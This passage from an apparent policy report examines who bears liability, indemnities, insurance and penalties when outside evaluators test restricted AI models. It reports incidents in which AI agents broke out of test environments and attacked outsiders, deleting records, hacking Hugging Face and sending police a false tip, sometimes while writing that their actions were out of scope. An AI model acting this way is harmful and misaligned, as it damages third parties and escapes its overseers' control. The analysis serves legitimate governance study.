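A simple rule would hold whoever controls the test environment responsible for any harm to outsiders. The controller can shut the machines down and decides whether they can reach the internet. Under this rule, AISI would be responsible for its own test, and Irregular for most of what happened in its environment. Anthropic's later assessment supports the rule, since the company believes none of its four incidents would have occurred if the environments had been isolated as intended.

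However, the controller may have to pay for harm that only the developer could have made less likely. AISI's figures imply that Mythos 5 went out of bounds in nine of its 43 runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in one of its 35, and the other five models in none of their 44. These rates aren't directly comparable, because some runs had faulty instructions and some agents found accounts and files that earlier agents had left behind. But if one model is much more likely than others to attack outsiders in similar conditions, a rule based on control makes the evaluator pay for harm caused by a defect in the developer's product, which a small nonprofit could not afford.

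A rule based on ownership would make the developer responsible for its model wherever it runs. Anthropic has also supplied some of the best evidence for this rule. In July it described its incidents as closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, in which a developer fails to train a model to behave as intended. It has since withdrawn that judgment. Its researchers reran Mythos 5 from points in the original transcript, after editing the evidence to make it clearer that the internet was real. The model still took offensive actions and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

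In Anthropic's simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of attempts, and two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so in about 30%. Anthropic is unsure how well the simulation predicts real behavior, but the difference suggests that developers can make such attacks less likely. Developers have more reason to do this if they have to pay for the damage.

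In the Irregular incidents, models from three developers got out through the same kind of flaw. If liability depended only on who owned the model, each developer would pay for harm caused by its own model, and the company whose environment had the flaw would pay nothing. Making developers pay for evaluators' mistakes could also take away much of the evaluators' independence, because developers would want to approve every test and keep their filters on. Evaluators could then no longer measure what the models do without those filters.

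The parties could instead share responsibility according to fault. Irregular would be responsible for the open connection, and Anthropic for failing to check it and for instructions that did not limit where the model could search. AISI would be responsible for its faulty instructions and its decision to leave internet access on. This approach fits the facts best because in most of these cases more than one party could have prevented the harm.

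But an outsider can suffer a loss without being able to prove that anyone was at fault. Courts usually treat common practice as evidence of reasonable care, though not conclusive proof, and AISI can say that other evaluators used the same settings. The organizations that the outsider would sue also hold the evidence. Anthropic needed weeks of experiments on its own models to decide that its first explanation was wrong, and a company that has just lost its records can't run those experiments.

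Sharing liability according to fault still seems the best rule between the parties to an access agreement, provided they assign roles in advance. The agreement could name one party for each of the six roles in the tables. If a failure in one of those roles causes harm, the named party would be presumed at fault unless it could show otherwise.

Suppose a university writes a hacking exercise, a broker hosts it and the developer switches off the model's filters. The agreement requires the broker to keep the environment offline, but the broker leaves a connection open. If the model then damages an outsider's server, the broker is responsible. The developer should share that responsibility if it knew that the model tended to go beyond its instructions and didn't warn the others. A duty to warn would not have helped with Mythos 5, because Anthropic says its testing before release did not reveal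 misbehavior this severe. But a developer that has since published such findings can't say it was unaware of the risk if it happens again.

### Claims that a contract can't remove

An access agreement can divide liability among the parties who sign it, but it can't remove an outsider's claim. Suppose Irregular had promised Anthropic in writing to take responsibility for any mistake in its environment. The company whose records Claude deleted never agreed to this, so it could still sue Anthropic, Irregular or both. The promise would only help Anthropic recover money from Irregular afterwards.

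This matters most when one party can't pay. Suppose the company spends $300,000 restoring its records, and a court finds Irregular 70% to blame and Anthropic 30%. In England the company could collect the full $300,000 from either, and in California the same usually applies to financial losses from a shared wrong. If Irregular had gone bankrupt, Anthropic would have to pay the full amount, even though the contract and the court had both assigned most of the responsibility to Irregular. A developer therefore has reason to care whether its broker and evaluators have enough money or insurance.

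The contract may also strengthen an outsider's case. If it makes the broker responsible for keeping a test offline, an outsider can cite that as evidence that the broker owed them a duty of care. The parties can't avoid this by leaving the job unassigned, because a court would then look at what each of them did, and an unassigned job is more likely to go undone.

Even outsiders with a good claim face several obstacles, including finding out that the attack happened. The organization affected in January 2026 could not have heard about it from Anthropic before August. *Strict liability is gaining traction* (Kahn, 2026) reports that an Anthropic agent also sent a false tip about a murder to the Philadelphia police, and that the company told the authorities only months later. The White House then ordered the leading AI companies to disclose known incidents immediately and help the affected organizations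 repair the damage. An access agreement should therefore specify who will notify affected outsiders.

The outsider also needs a loss that the law will compensate. The maintainer who rejected the AISI agent's code lost some time but probably can't sue anyone for negligence. The company with the deleted records has a much stronger case. Its customers might lose a day's sales while it restores the records, but a negligence claim probably wouldn't cover that purely financial loss. California's anti-hacking law, by contrast, lets a computer's owner recover the cost of checking whether an intruder changed anything. Owners of the 15 systems that ran Claude's package might have such costs even if they found no damage, but to recover them they would have to prove that someone violated the law.

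Suing a government evaluator is even harder, because foreign states have immunity from many lawsuits in US courts. An American harmed by AISI's agents might have to sue in the UK. GitHub, however, confirmed that the agents' activity violated its terms of service. It might be able to sue AISI for breach of contract if a court decided that an agent can accept those terms on AISI's behalf.

None of the companies involved in the Irregular incidents told Martin whether the victims were considering legal action or whether the police had been in touch. Criminal charges would be difficult where the staff honestly believed the test was offline, because hacking offenses generally require knowledge or intent.

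### The lawsuits over Hugging Face

A nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), rather than Hugging Face, filed the first lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack, suing OpenAI in San Francisco on September 29, 2026. *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) cites a CNBC report that this appears to be the first public case seeking to hold an AI developer liable for harm that its rogue systems caused.

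Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) details the complaint, in which LASST alleges that OpenAI violated California's anti-hacking law by knowingly accessing Hugging Face's computers without permission, or causing such access. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of an unreleased model without the filters it uses on public products, and about 700 agents took part in the attack.

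LASST cites section 1714.46 of California's Civil Code, in force since January 2026, against a possible argument by OpenAI that the agents acted on their own. The section applies to a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff, and prevents that defendant from arguing as a defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The wording could also cover an evaluator that uses someone else's model, or a university team that retrains one. The section doesn't make any of them automatically liable, because a defendant can still argue that it took reasonable care or that somebody else was partly at fault.

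The word "knowingly" may be LASST's biggest difficulty. Ruling out the excuse that the AI acted alone doesn't prove that anyone at OpenAI knew about the attack. LASST alleges that the agents had reached the internet by May 26 and that OpenAI took a compromised internal tool offline on July 5, then restarted the tests two days later. The attack on Hugging Face followed on July 10 and 11. If OpenAI understood in early July that its agents had broken out, restarting the tests looks reckless, but a court might still hold that recklessness isn't knowledge. LASST also quotes written reasoning in which agents described their actions as unethical and out of scope. Courts have barely considered whether a company "knows" what its agents wrote to themselves.

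LASST sued under California's Unfair Competition Law and must also show that it was injured itself. It says its staff diverted dozens of hours from other projects to brief regulators and the public about the attack. OpenAI can argue that choosing to hold briefings isn't an injury. LASST wants a court order forbidding OpenAI and its agents from knowingly accessing other people's computers without authorization. It does not ask for damages, so Hugging Face won't receive any money even if LASST wins. LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, said the nonprofit sued because Hugging Face, the obvious plaintiff, was doing nothing, and he attributed that inaction to "structural reasons". Companies that work with the leading developers may well hesitate to sue one.

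OpenAI called the lawsuit "completely without merit". On November 16, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, also sued OpenAI, accusing it of creating a public nuisance and of unfair competition. Bonta wants civil penalties and changes to OpenAI's business practices, according to Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026). OpenAI responded that Bonta had singled it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. Neither case appears to have a ruling yet.

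Bonta's case against OpenAI relies heavily on fault. According to Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, Bonta argues in the complaint that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. Bonta also accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. If a state attorney general struggles to get the records, a small business with a damaged server will find it much harder to prove fault.

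These cases may not settle how a court would divide responsibility between a developer and an outside evaluator in brokered access. OpenAI supplied the model, lowered its safeguards, built the environment and ran the test, so rules based on control, ownership and fault would all assign responsibility to OpenAI.

Anthropic has warned investors that liability for autonomous AI remains an open legal question, Kovacs (2026) reports in *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit*. In its prospectus, Anthropic also expresses uncertainty about contract protections, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Flags 'Significant & Unpredictable' Legal Risk From Autonomous AI Agents*. The doubt about contracts is worth taking seriously because Anthropic writes many of its own, even though companies have good reason to list every conceivable risk in a prospectus, since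 investors may sue over one they left out.

Stan (2026), in *When a rogue AI agent hacks a company, who is liable?*, argues that the law would be clear if a person had broken into those companies, but that nobody can yet say who is liable for an agent. This is true under hacking laws that depend on what somebody knew or intended, but less true of negligence, which depends on whether the people who set up the test took reasonable care. They can be careless even if they didn't foresee exactly what the agent would do.

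The standard of reasonable care has probably become stricter since July. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler wrote that two disclosures in nine days showed the risk was no longer hypothetical, though they didn't establish an industry pattern. An evaluator that left a hacking test connected to the internet in June might have persuaded a court that nobody expected an agent to attack outsiders, but that defense would be much weaker for an evaluator that did the same in December without extra precautions.

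### Liability without proof of fault

Under strict liability, outsiders would not have to prove fault, because a person or company is responsible for the harm they cause even if they were not careless and did not intend it. Kahn gives the example of a tiger, whose owner in many places must pay for any injury it causes, even if the owner took precautions. Strict liability is gaining support as a way to control the risks of frontier AI.

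The case for strict liability is strong when a test harms outsiders. They get no special benefit from the test and had no chance to refuse the risk, while the developer and the evaluator chose to run the test. Strict liability would also stop a defendant from avoiding payment by showing that everyone else in the field took the same risk. A fault rule gives a company little financial reason to be safer than a court would require. If the company has to pay for all the harm it causes, it gains from any precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents.

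According to the article's summary, strict liability might not work, might restrict open-source AI, and might push AI companies into their customers' businesses. One reason it might not work is that a company can lose only what it has. If an agent could cause $50 billion of damage and the evaluator has $2 million, liability above $2 million gives the evaluator no further reason to be careful. Open-source developers would be exposed because they can't supervise people who download their models. Presumably, a developer that must pay for its customers' accidents might prefer to do the customers' work itself.

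Strict liability for outside tests would give developers another reason to refuse outside researchers. But developers might cause just as much harm in their own tests, as OpenAI did, so refusing would not necessarily make anyone safer.

Strict liability also leaves open who should pay when the owner and the person in control are different. In England, the Animals Act 1971 counts both the owner and the possessor of a dangerous animal as its keepers, so someone injured by a tiger at a vet's clinic may be able to sue the tiger's owner or the vet. The same approach to AI would let an outsider sue either the developer or the evaluator. That would be generous to the outsider, but small evaluators would need a developer or an insurer to cover claims against them.

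Courts may consider strict liability for AI before any legislature acts. Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI in June 2026 on claims that included strict liability and negligence, according to PPC Land (2026). That case concerns ChatGPT's risks to the public, not hacking by agents, so even a win for Florida might not apply to a security test.

The parties to an access agreement could, without waiting for the courts, promise to pay any outsider's direct costs, such as checking systems and restoring data, up to a fixed amount per incident and without requiring proof of fault. The agreement would need to let outsiders enforce the promise, since non-parties normally can't. It would also need to say that accepting the money doesn't waive a larger claim. Otherwise, the developer could use a quick payment of $20,000 to end a case worth far more. The promise wouldn't cover a catastrophe, but it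 would have suited most of the known victims of the Irregular tests, who needed to hear about the intrusion quickly and get help with repairs.

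## Indemnities, liability caps and insurance

A third party whose server is damaged has good reason to sue whoever has the most money, which in brokered access is normally the developer. An indemnity can shift the cost of that claim to the university or the broker, or protect them if the third party sues them instead. How much of the cost shifts depends on the indemnity's wording and on whether the party that gave it can pay.

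### The parts of an indemnity clause

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, which business customers accept when they use its models, contain a short example. The terms would apply to a broker that opened an ordinary business account, and a lawyer drafting an access agreement might start from similar wording, although Anthropic didn't write the terms for research on restricted models.

The customer promises to defend Anthropic against certain claims by third parties, and to pay any resulting judgment or settlement that the customer approves. If an experiment led to such a claim, the customer would pay for the lawyers as well as the damages. The promise doesn't cover Anthropic's own losses, such as the weeks its staff might spend working out what the model did.

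The customer's indemnity covers claims related to its inputs, meaning whatever the customer or its users send to the model, and claims related to use that breaks Anthropic's rules. Suppose a broker holds the account and a university team tells the model to break into a practice network, but the model attacks a real company's server. The team's instruction was an input, so the company's claim is arguably related to it. The broker might then have to pay even though everyone followed the approved protocol, because the indemnity for input-related claims doesn't require fault.

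The customer doesn't have to pay to the extent that the claim arises from Anthropic's own fraud, willful misconduct, lawbreaking or breach of the agreement, but this exception doesn't list ordinary negligence. If Anthropic forgot to mention that the model often went beyond its instructions, it could argue that the broker must still pay. California law governs the terms for US customers, and courts there generally expect explicit wording before making one party pay for another's active negligence. An access agreement can prevent this dispute by stating whose negligence the indemnity covers.

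The party that pays for the defense also runs it. When the customer pays, it chooses the lawyers, sets the strategy and negotiates any settlement, although Anthropic can reasonably reject a settlement that would require it to admit wrongdoing or accept a continuing duty. This makes sense in an ordinary dispute, because the paying party wants to keep the cost down. In a dispute over a restricted model, it could put a small broker in charge of a case that depends on the developer's confidential records. The developer might prefer to run the defense itself and bill the broker, but the broker would then need some control over the cost.

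Anthropic must also tell the customer promptly about a claim and cooperate in the defense. If late notice materially harms the defense, the customer no longer has to pay.

California law distinguishes an indemnity against liability, which the protected party can use as soon as it becomes liable, from an indemnity against damages or costs, which normally requires it to pay first. A broker that has $5 million and owes a $20 million judgment needs the first kind, because it couldn't pay the judgment before seeking reimbursement.

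### Caps and carve-outs

A liability cap limits what one party to a contract can recover from another, and a carve-out is a kind of loss or conduct to which the cap doesn't apply. Anthropic's cap protects both sides and equals the fees the customer paid over the previous 12 months, but indemnities are carved out. A customer that had paid $50,000 in that period would owe Anthropic at most $50,000 for leaking a confidential document. If an outsider won $20 million from Anthropic on a claim covered by the customer's indemnity, the customer would owe all of it.

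A liability cap based on fees works badly when access is free, as research access often is. A cap of twelve months' fees would be zero, so neither side could recover anything for a breach, but the university's indemnity would still be unlimited. An access agreement should therefore state its cap as a fixed sum. The Council on Governmental Relations (2021), an association of US research institutions, gives a similar warning about contracts for sharing biological materials, which people may treat as inconsequential because money rarely changes hands, although they are binding and can involve liability.

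OpenAI's services agreement of May 2025 limits liability in two ways. It excludes indirect losses, such as lost profits, and caps total liability at what the customer paid in the previous 12 months. The two limits have different exceptions. If a customer such as a university leaks confidential information, the exclusion doesn't apply, so OpenAI can claim for lost profits. The cap still applies unless the customer was grossly negligent or acted with willful misconduct.

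A newer version of the agreement took effect on January 1, 2026, according to ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks changes to companies' terms. The edition for US federal buyers, which the General Services Administration approved on April 30, 2026, has the same two limits. It adds exceptions to the cap for fraud and for injury or death caused by the supplier's negligence.

Researchers who test safeguards are in a particularly weak position under the 2025 agreement, because it forbids customers to bypass OpenAI's "protective measures or safety mitigations". A team that did so would be in breach, so it would have to indemnify OpenAI against outsiders' claims related to the test and could also owe OpenAI for indirect losses. OpenAI might argue that the cap didn't apply because the team bypassed the safeguards on purpose, which made the breach willful. The access agreement should therefore override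 the ordinary terms on the indemnity and the cap, as well as those on permission to use the account.

In 2025 California's Supreme Court held that a contract can't limit damages for willful injury to another party. Under that ruling, a biologist who deliberately sold a toxin recipe probably couldn't rely on a liability cap to avoid paying for intentional harm. The cap could still apply to an ordinary breach of contract, such as publishing two weeks early.

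### One-way and mutual promises

Indemnities between developers and customers used to be more one-sided. The Future of Life Institute's *Can we rely on information sharing?* (2023) compared five developers' terms and found that Anthropic required the broadest indemnity from business customers. They had to cover essentially any claim related to their access to its models, even if they had not broken its terms.

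Anthropic and its customers currently indemnify each other, but not equally. Anthropic covers claims that a customer's paid and permitted use of the service, or the resulting outputs, violated someone's intellectual property rights. A university with free access would therefore not be covered. Anthropic's indemnity also doesn't cover the claim that should worry a university most, that a model attacked someone or helped to injure them.

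OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated in November, also limit its indemnity for outputs to intellectual property claims. The indemnity does not apply if the customer disabled or ignored relevant safety features, and it does not cover preview or early-access services. A team testing an unreleased model with its filters off could therefore lose protection for either reason. OpenAI reasonably excludes such use from an indemnity meant for ordinary customers, but these exclusions rule out much of what researchers do. A broker that wants the developer to cover harm from approved tests will have to negotiate that separately.

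OpenAI's *Merchant feed terms of service*, for businesses that supply it with product listings, are one-sided. The merchant indemnifies OpenAI, and a cap that mentions only OpenAI limits its total liability to $1,000. A merchant might tolerate such terms because it knows roughly what can go wrong with a product listing, but they would be dangerous for a university studying a model whose behavior nobody fully understands.

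A broker can also owe the developer more than it can recover from the university. Suppose it has promised to cover the developer for any claim arising from research, but the university has promised to cover the broker only if the university was careless. If a model attacks an outsider during a test in which nobody was careless, the broker must cover the developer and cannot recover the money from anyone. The broker should either obtain the same promise from the university that it gives the developer, or promise the developer no more than it can recover. Many universities, however, would refuse to sign a promise that applies even when they are not at fault.

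### Contracts under which each party answers for its own acts

Research institutions often avoid indemnities. The Federal Demonstration Partnership (FDP), a group of US research institutions and federal agencies, publishes a template for transferring data between institutions. In the version from FDP (2024), neither side gives an indemnity. The recipient accepts all liability for damages from its use, storage, disclosure or disposal of the data, except where the law prohibits this. The provider isn't liable to the recipient for losses from the recipient's use, unless the provider was grossly negligent or committed willful misconduct.

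Accepting liability protects the provider much less than an indemnity would. Suppose a hospital sends records to a university, the university exposes them, and a patient sues the hospital. An indemnity would require the university to pay for the hospital's lawyers and any judgment. Under the FDP template, the hospital has to defend itself and can't simply pass the costs on to the university. It can argue that the university caused the harm, and it may be able to recover some of the loss by claiming breach of contract.

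The Uniform Biological Material Transfer Agreement of 1995 has nearly the same liability clause for materials such as cell lines. WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency, reproduces the agreement in full. It describes the material as experimental and possibly hazardous, which would also suit an unreleased AI model. Unlike the FDP template, it doesn't expressly rule out an indemnity, so a provider could try to argue that a recipient that "assumes all liability" must also reimburse the provider. The FDP template's extra sentence prevents that dispute.

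The biological agreement favors the provider, but it is fairer than it looks because it covers transfers between nonprofit organizations. A university that receives mice this year may send out a virus sample next year, so over time the clause helps it about as often as it hurts it. With AI models, the developer would always be the provider and the university always the recipient. Copying the clause into a model agreement would make the university bear the risk every time, including the risk of harm from the developer's carelessness, unless it amounts to gross negligence.

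The biological agreement also has an intermediary with almost no responsibility, the technology managers' association AUTM, which keeps the signed master agreements and lists the institutions that have joined. AUTM's *Uniform Biological Material Transfer Agreement* page warns that institutions rely on the list at their own risk, and AUTM doesn't vouch for the authority of the people who signed. A model broker that only kept a register could reasonably take the same position, but not one that charged developers for vetting researchers, because the developers would be paying for vetting they weren't allowed to rely on.

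NHS England's contract for its secure environment makes each side responsible for the people it brings in. NHS England is responsible for its subcontractors' acts as if they were its own, and the institution that uses the data must ensure that its researchers keep to the user agreement. A brokered agreement also needs to establish which side is responsible for a mistake, but such clauses don't by themselves require either side to pay for a claim that a third party brings against the other.

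| Agreement | What the user promises | What the owner promises | Cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, commercial | To cover outside claims over its inputs or forbidden use | To cover intellectual property claims over paid, permitted use | 12 months' fees, but none on indemnities |
| OpenAI, commercial, May 2025 | To cover outside claims over forbidden use, its applications or its content | To cover intellectual property claims | 12 months' payments, with no cap on indemnities, gross negligence or willful misconduct |
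| OpenAI, federal, April 2026 | No indemnity | To cover intellectual property claims | As above, with further exceptions |
| FDP data template | To accept liability for its own use, without an indemnity | To answer for gross negligence or willful misconduct, without an indemnity | None |
| Biological material agreement | To accept liability for its own use | To answer for gross negligence or willful misconduct | None |

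Even if the broker and the university are each liable for their own negligence, the agreement must specify who pays for losses when nobody was negligent. The developer is the obvious choice, since it can usually afford the loss and knows the model best.

### Why many public bodies can't give indemnities

A US federal agency normally can't sign an unlimited indemnity. The Anti-Deficiency Act forbids federal officials to spend or commit more money than Congress has appropriated. Nobody knows in advance how much an outsider might claim, so an official who signs an open-ended indemnity may be committing money the agency doesn't have. Officials who knowingly and willfully break the Act can face prosecution. Congress can authorize exceptions, as it did for nuclear accidents under the Price-Anderson Act.

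OpenAI adapted its agreement for federal buyers by removing the customer's indemnity that appears in its commercial agreement. The clause is marked "[Reserved]" so that later clauses keep their numbers. OpenAI still indemnifies the agency. The agreement also preserves the Justice Department's right to defend lawsuits against the United States, so OpenAI can't insist on running the defense, as it could for a private customer.

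The agency still bears some responsibility without an indemnity. OpenAI can bring a claim for breach under the law on federal contract disputes, subject to the cap. An outsider harmed by a federal employee's negligence may be able to sue the government under the Federal Tort Claims Act, although the Act has important exceptions. NIST's template for testing chatbots likewise leaves claims to federal statutes. Under these arrangements, the developer gives up the right to have the agency reimburse its costs from an outsider's lawsuit.

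Many state universities face similar restrictions. Some state constitutions limit the debts a public body can take on. Sovereign immunity, the rule that a state can't be sued without its consent, may also prevent a university from accepting liability by contract. In Texas, public universities commonly agree to an indemnity only to the extent the state's constitution and laws allow, though some public universities can give an indemnity in proportion to their own negligence. The FDP's approach avoids the need to investigate each state's law. State institutions do use its templates, and CU Boulder's page *Data Transfer and Use Agreements (DTUA/DUAs)* confirms that the university is one of them.

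Qualifying an indemnity with "except to the extent prohibited by law" makes a contract easier to sign, but it can hide how little protection the other side gets. If state law prohibits the whole indemnity, a developer might rely for years on a promise that was worthless from the start. It is better for the broker to ask the university before signing which promises it can lawfully make, what limits apply and whether it has insurance or a state fund for such claims.

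A public body can offer a capped indemnity more easily than an unlimited one, but it still needs the money to be available. A US federal agency that promised to cover up to $1 million would normally need legal authority and enough funds for the full amount. UK government departments need Treasury approval for unusual indemnities, so the AI Security Institute could face a similar difficulty.

A developer that insisted on an unlimited indemnity would therefore exclude many public universities and government evaluators, however careful they were. It would be left with private institutions and with small organizations willing to sign indemnities they couldn't pay.

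### A hypothetical: 200 projects and a $20 million loss

The following numbers are invented. Suppose a broker runs 200 projects a year, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing an outsider a $20 million loss. The expected loss is 200 × 0.001 × $20 million = $4 million a year, or $20,000 per project.

The chance that a given project causes no loss is 0.999. If the projects are independent, the chance that none of the 200 causes a loss is 0.999 to the power of 200, or about 82%. That leaves an 18% chance of at least one loss in a year, which rises to about 63% over five years. A broker with these risks would probably face a $20 million claim eventually.

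The broker has $5 million in assets, so it can pay only a quarter of one claim. If it promised to cover every loss and started each year with $5 million, it would lose all of that money in 18% of years, or about $0.9 million a year on average. Others would bear the remaining $3.1 million of the expected annual loss.

Suppose one of the tests goes wrong, and the outsider sues the developer and collects the full $20 million. The table shows who ends up paying under different agreements. It leaves out legal fees and assumes the developer has no other claim against anyone. The insurance policy pays up to $10 million a year, after the broker pays the first $500,000 of each claim.

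| Who gives the indemnity | University | Broker | Insurer | Developer |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Nobody | $0 | $0 | $0 | $20m |
| A university with ample funds | $20m | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| A university whose state law voids the promise | $0 | $0 | $0 | $20m |
| The broker, without a cap | $0 | $5m | $0 | $15m |
| The broker, with a $2m cap | $0 | $2m | $0 | $18m |
| The broker, with a $10m cap and insurance | $0 | $0.5m | $9.5m | $10m |
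| The same broker, if the insurer refuses to pay | $0 | $5m | $0 | $15m |
| The developer | $0 | $0 | $0 | $20m |

The university's indemnity shifts the whole cost to the university only if the university can pay it and the indemnity is lawful. Even then, the university would owe $20 million over a project that might have had a $200,000 grant. A sensible university would refuse the indemnity or bar its researchers from the riskiest tests, which are often the ones most worth doing.

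If the broker's promise is unlimited, the developer recovers only $5 million, and paying it puts the broker out of business. The other 199 projects would lose their host, and the next outsider with a claim against the broker would get nothing. With a $2 million cap, the developer recovers $3 million less, but the broker survives. A developer that expects to need the broker next year may prefer the cap.

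An indemnity from the developer changes the result only when the outsider sues someone else. Suppose the outsider can prove a case only against the broker, because the broker left a connection to the internet open. Without the indemnity, the outsider collects $5 million and bears the remaining $15 million loss. With it, the outsider can collect the full $20 million, provided that the developer must pay when the broker becomes liable and not only after the broker has paid.

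The main objection to the developer's indemnity is that it may make the broker careless, and a cap has the same effect. Suppose a monitoring system would cost the broker $1 million a year and, by halving the risk, prevent $2 million a year in expected losses. The system is worth buying. But a broker with a $2 million cap on each claim expects to pay only $400,000 a year, so halving the risk would save it $200,000. That saving alone would not justify the system, so the contract would have to require it. The developer could also exclude deliberate misuse and gross negligence from its indemnity, and make the broker pay the first $500,000 of any loss caused by the broker's carelessness.

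Insurance makes the arrangement much more workable. In this example the insurer would expect to pay out about $1.7 million a year, or nearly $9,000 per project, and would charge more than that to cover its expenses and make a profit. The cover could also run out, because a $9.5 million payout on one claim would leave only $500,000 for a second claim that year. The chance of two or more losses in a year is a little under 2%. The broker should therefore cap its total liability for the year as well as its liability for each claim.

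The assumption that projects are independent is probably too optimistic. A broker may run all its tests in the same computing environment, and Irregular's faulty environment affected tests for three developers. If one mistake can cause several losses, the average loss could stay at $4 million a year, but a bad year could cost $60 million or $100 million. Insurers worry about this because many claims at once can exhaust funds that would easily have covered the same claims spread over decades.

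### What insurance covers

A general liability policy pays mainly for injury to other people and damage to their property. An errors and omissions policy covers financial losses caused by mistakes in professional work, and a cyber policy covers many of the costs of hacking and data leaks. A badly contained test might lead to claims under all three, for example if a model deleted a clinic's records, delayed a patient's treatment and left the broker's client with an evaluation it couldn't use.

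Since January 2026, US insurers have been able to use standard forms from ISO that exclude generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code) from commercial general liability (CGL) cover. Insurance brokers are urging businesses to check what cover they still have (Recamara, 2026, *AI exclusions are spreading through commercial policies*). By September, the exclusion was already on thousands of policies (Rosanes, 2026, *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies*).

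The trend has continued through the year. In July, insurers were preparing to exclude AI, according to *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026). By November, exclusions were also spreading through errors and omissions policies, and most customers had not checked their cover, according to *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026).

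These reports are about ordinary businesses, many of which use AI for only part of their work. If a law firm's policy excludes generative AI, the firm is still covered when a visitor slips on its stairs. A model broker with the same exclusion might be covered for accidents like that but almost nothing else, because nearly every serious claim against it would involve a model's behaviour. A university should also check its policy, even if it sees itself as a buyer of AI rather than a tester.

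Many policies don't mention AI, and they may not cover it. Rosanes (2026), in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*, reports that the market is split, with no clear standard, and that policies that don't mention AI could lead to disputed claims. For example, a cyber policy might cover "unauthorized access by a third party". If an approved model leaves its test environment and copies the university's payroll, the insurer could argue that the university had given the model access and that software isn't a third party. The university might win, but perhaps only after years in court.

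*Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* (Saini, 2026) reports that John Doyle, chief executive of Marsh, which arranges insurance for companies, said broad exclusions could create "real confusion and uncertainty" and called for a more nuanced approach. Doyle's point is sound, although Marsh has a commercial interest in keeping insurance available. So much software now contains AI that a broad exclusion could remove cover for accidents in which the AI played only a small part.

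Even without an AI exclusion, a broker's policy may not cover a claim. Liability policies often exclude liability that the policyholder has only because it agreed to it in a contract. A broker's policy might therefore cover its negligence but not a no-fault indemnity it gave to a developer. Insurers also generally refuse to pay for deliberate harm by the policyholder, so a policy may not cover misuse by a researcher. Many professional and cyber policies cover only claims made while the policy is in force, but an outsider who learns of an attack eight months later may bring a claim after the broker has changed insurers or closed.

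No published insurance policy appears to be designed for outside tests of restricted models. A broker should therefore describe its riskiest work to an insurer in plain terms, including tests with safeguards switched off, and ask for written confirmation that the policy covers it. The broker should also check that the cover includes any indemnity it has given and continues for several years after a project ends. The developer can ask to be named as an additional insured party on the broker's policy, which lets it claim from the insurer directly. An ordinary certificate of insurance shows that a policy exists but usually doesn't list its exclusions.

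Governments could make cover easier to obtain. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends that they quickly approve or reject insurers' requests to exclude AI, and that governments buying AI from leading developers require explicit insurance for AI-related risks. Two of the paper's many authors work at the AI Underwriting Company, which has an obvious interest in that market. The requirement would still be useful, because a large government buyer can demand terms that a university can't. But it would apply to developers, so an evaluator would benefit only if the developer's policy also covered outside tests.

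The same paper supports safe harbors for good-faith auditors if they follow established best practices and the protection leaves no liability gap. Such a gap could easily arise. If a law protected the evaluator from claims and the developer showed that it had done nothing wrong, an injured outsider would have nobody to sue. A government that gives evaluators this protection should therefore make someone else responsible for the outsider's loss, or provide a fund to cover it.

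If no insurer will offer a suitable policy, developers could create such a fund themselves. In the hypothetical, five developers could pay in $4 million each, for a total of $20 million, enough to cover one full loss. They would have to add a little under $4 million a year on average to keep it full. They would also need to agree that paying into the fund gave them no right to choose the projects. Otherwise, they could use its cost as a reason to reject research they disliked.

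## Penalties for breaking an access agreement

Penalties are meant to make people keep the agreement, whereas indemnities, insurance and shared funds determine who pays after a loss. Many penalties can be applied even if nobody has lost money. For example, a team that has stored a model's access key carelessly for a year may have caused no damage, so suing it would achieve little, but the broker can still suspend the team until it fixes the problem.

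### From a warning to a prison sentence

The table lists the main sanctions in order of severity, but only roughly, since a scientist whose career depends on one model might rather pay $5,000 in damages than lose access permanently.

| Sanction | Who imposes it | What a private broker needs |
|---|---|---|
| Warning and retraining | Broker, developer or employer | A clause in the agreement |
| Suspending or banning the researcher | Whoever controls access | A clause in the agreement |
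| Ending access for the whole institution | Whoever controls access | A clause that the institution has signed |
| Notice to funders | Broker, though the funder decides what to do | Consent in the agreement to share the finding |
| Damages | A court, unless the parties settle | A breach and a provable loss |
| Liquidated damages, a sum fixed in advance for a specified breach | A court, if the other side won't pay | A sum that the court will enforce |
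| Regulatory fine | A regulator | A statute |
| Prosecution | A prosecutor, through the courts | A statute |

A private broker can create the first six by contract, but not the last two. Calling a charge a "fine" in the agreement makes no difference, because a court would still ask whether it was enforceable as liquidated damages.

The UK Data Service's *Licence compliance policy* (2026) sets out an unusually full range of penalties. The service supplies social and economic data to researchers and puts most of its restricted data in two classes. "Safeguarded" data is effectively anonymous in most cases. "Controlled" data includes personal information, and researchers can use it only in a secure environment called SecureLab. The first penalty for a breach may be retraining, a suspension of four, six or 12 months, or a permanent ban on using controlled data or all data. The service can also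 refer the case to the data's owner, which may take further action.

The policy gives examples of what particular breaches can cost. ESRC is the Economic and Social Research Council, a public research funder.

| Breach | Researcher | Institution |
|---|---|---|
| Not telling the service about publications | Suspension until the researcher puts it right | None listed |
| Breaking SecureLab's security rules | Temporary or permanent suspension, and up to 5 years without ESRC funding | 1-year suspension and 1 year without ESRC funding |
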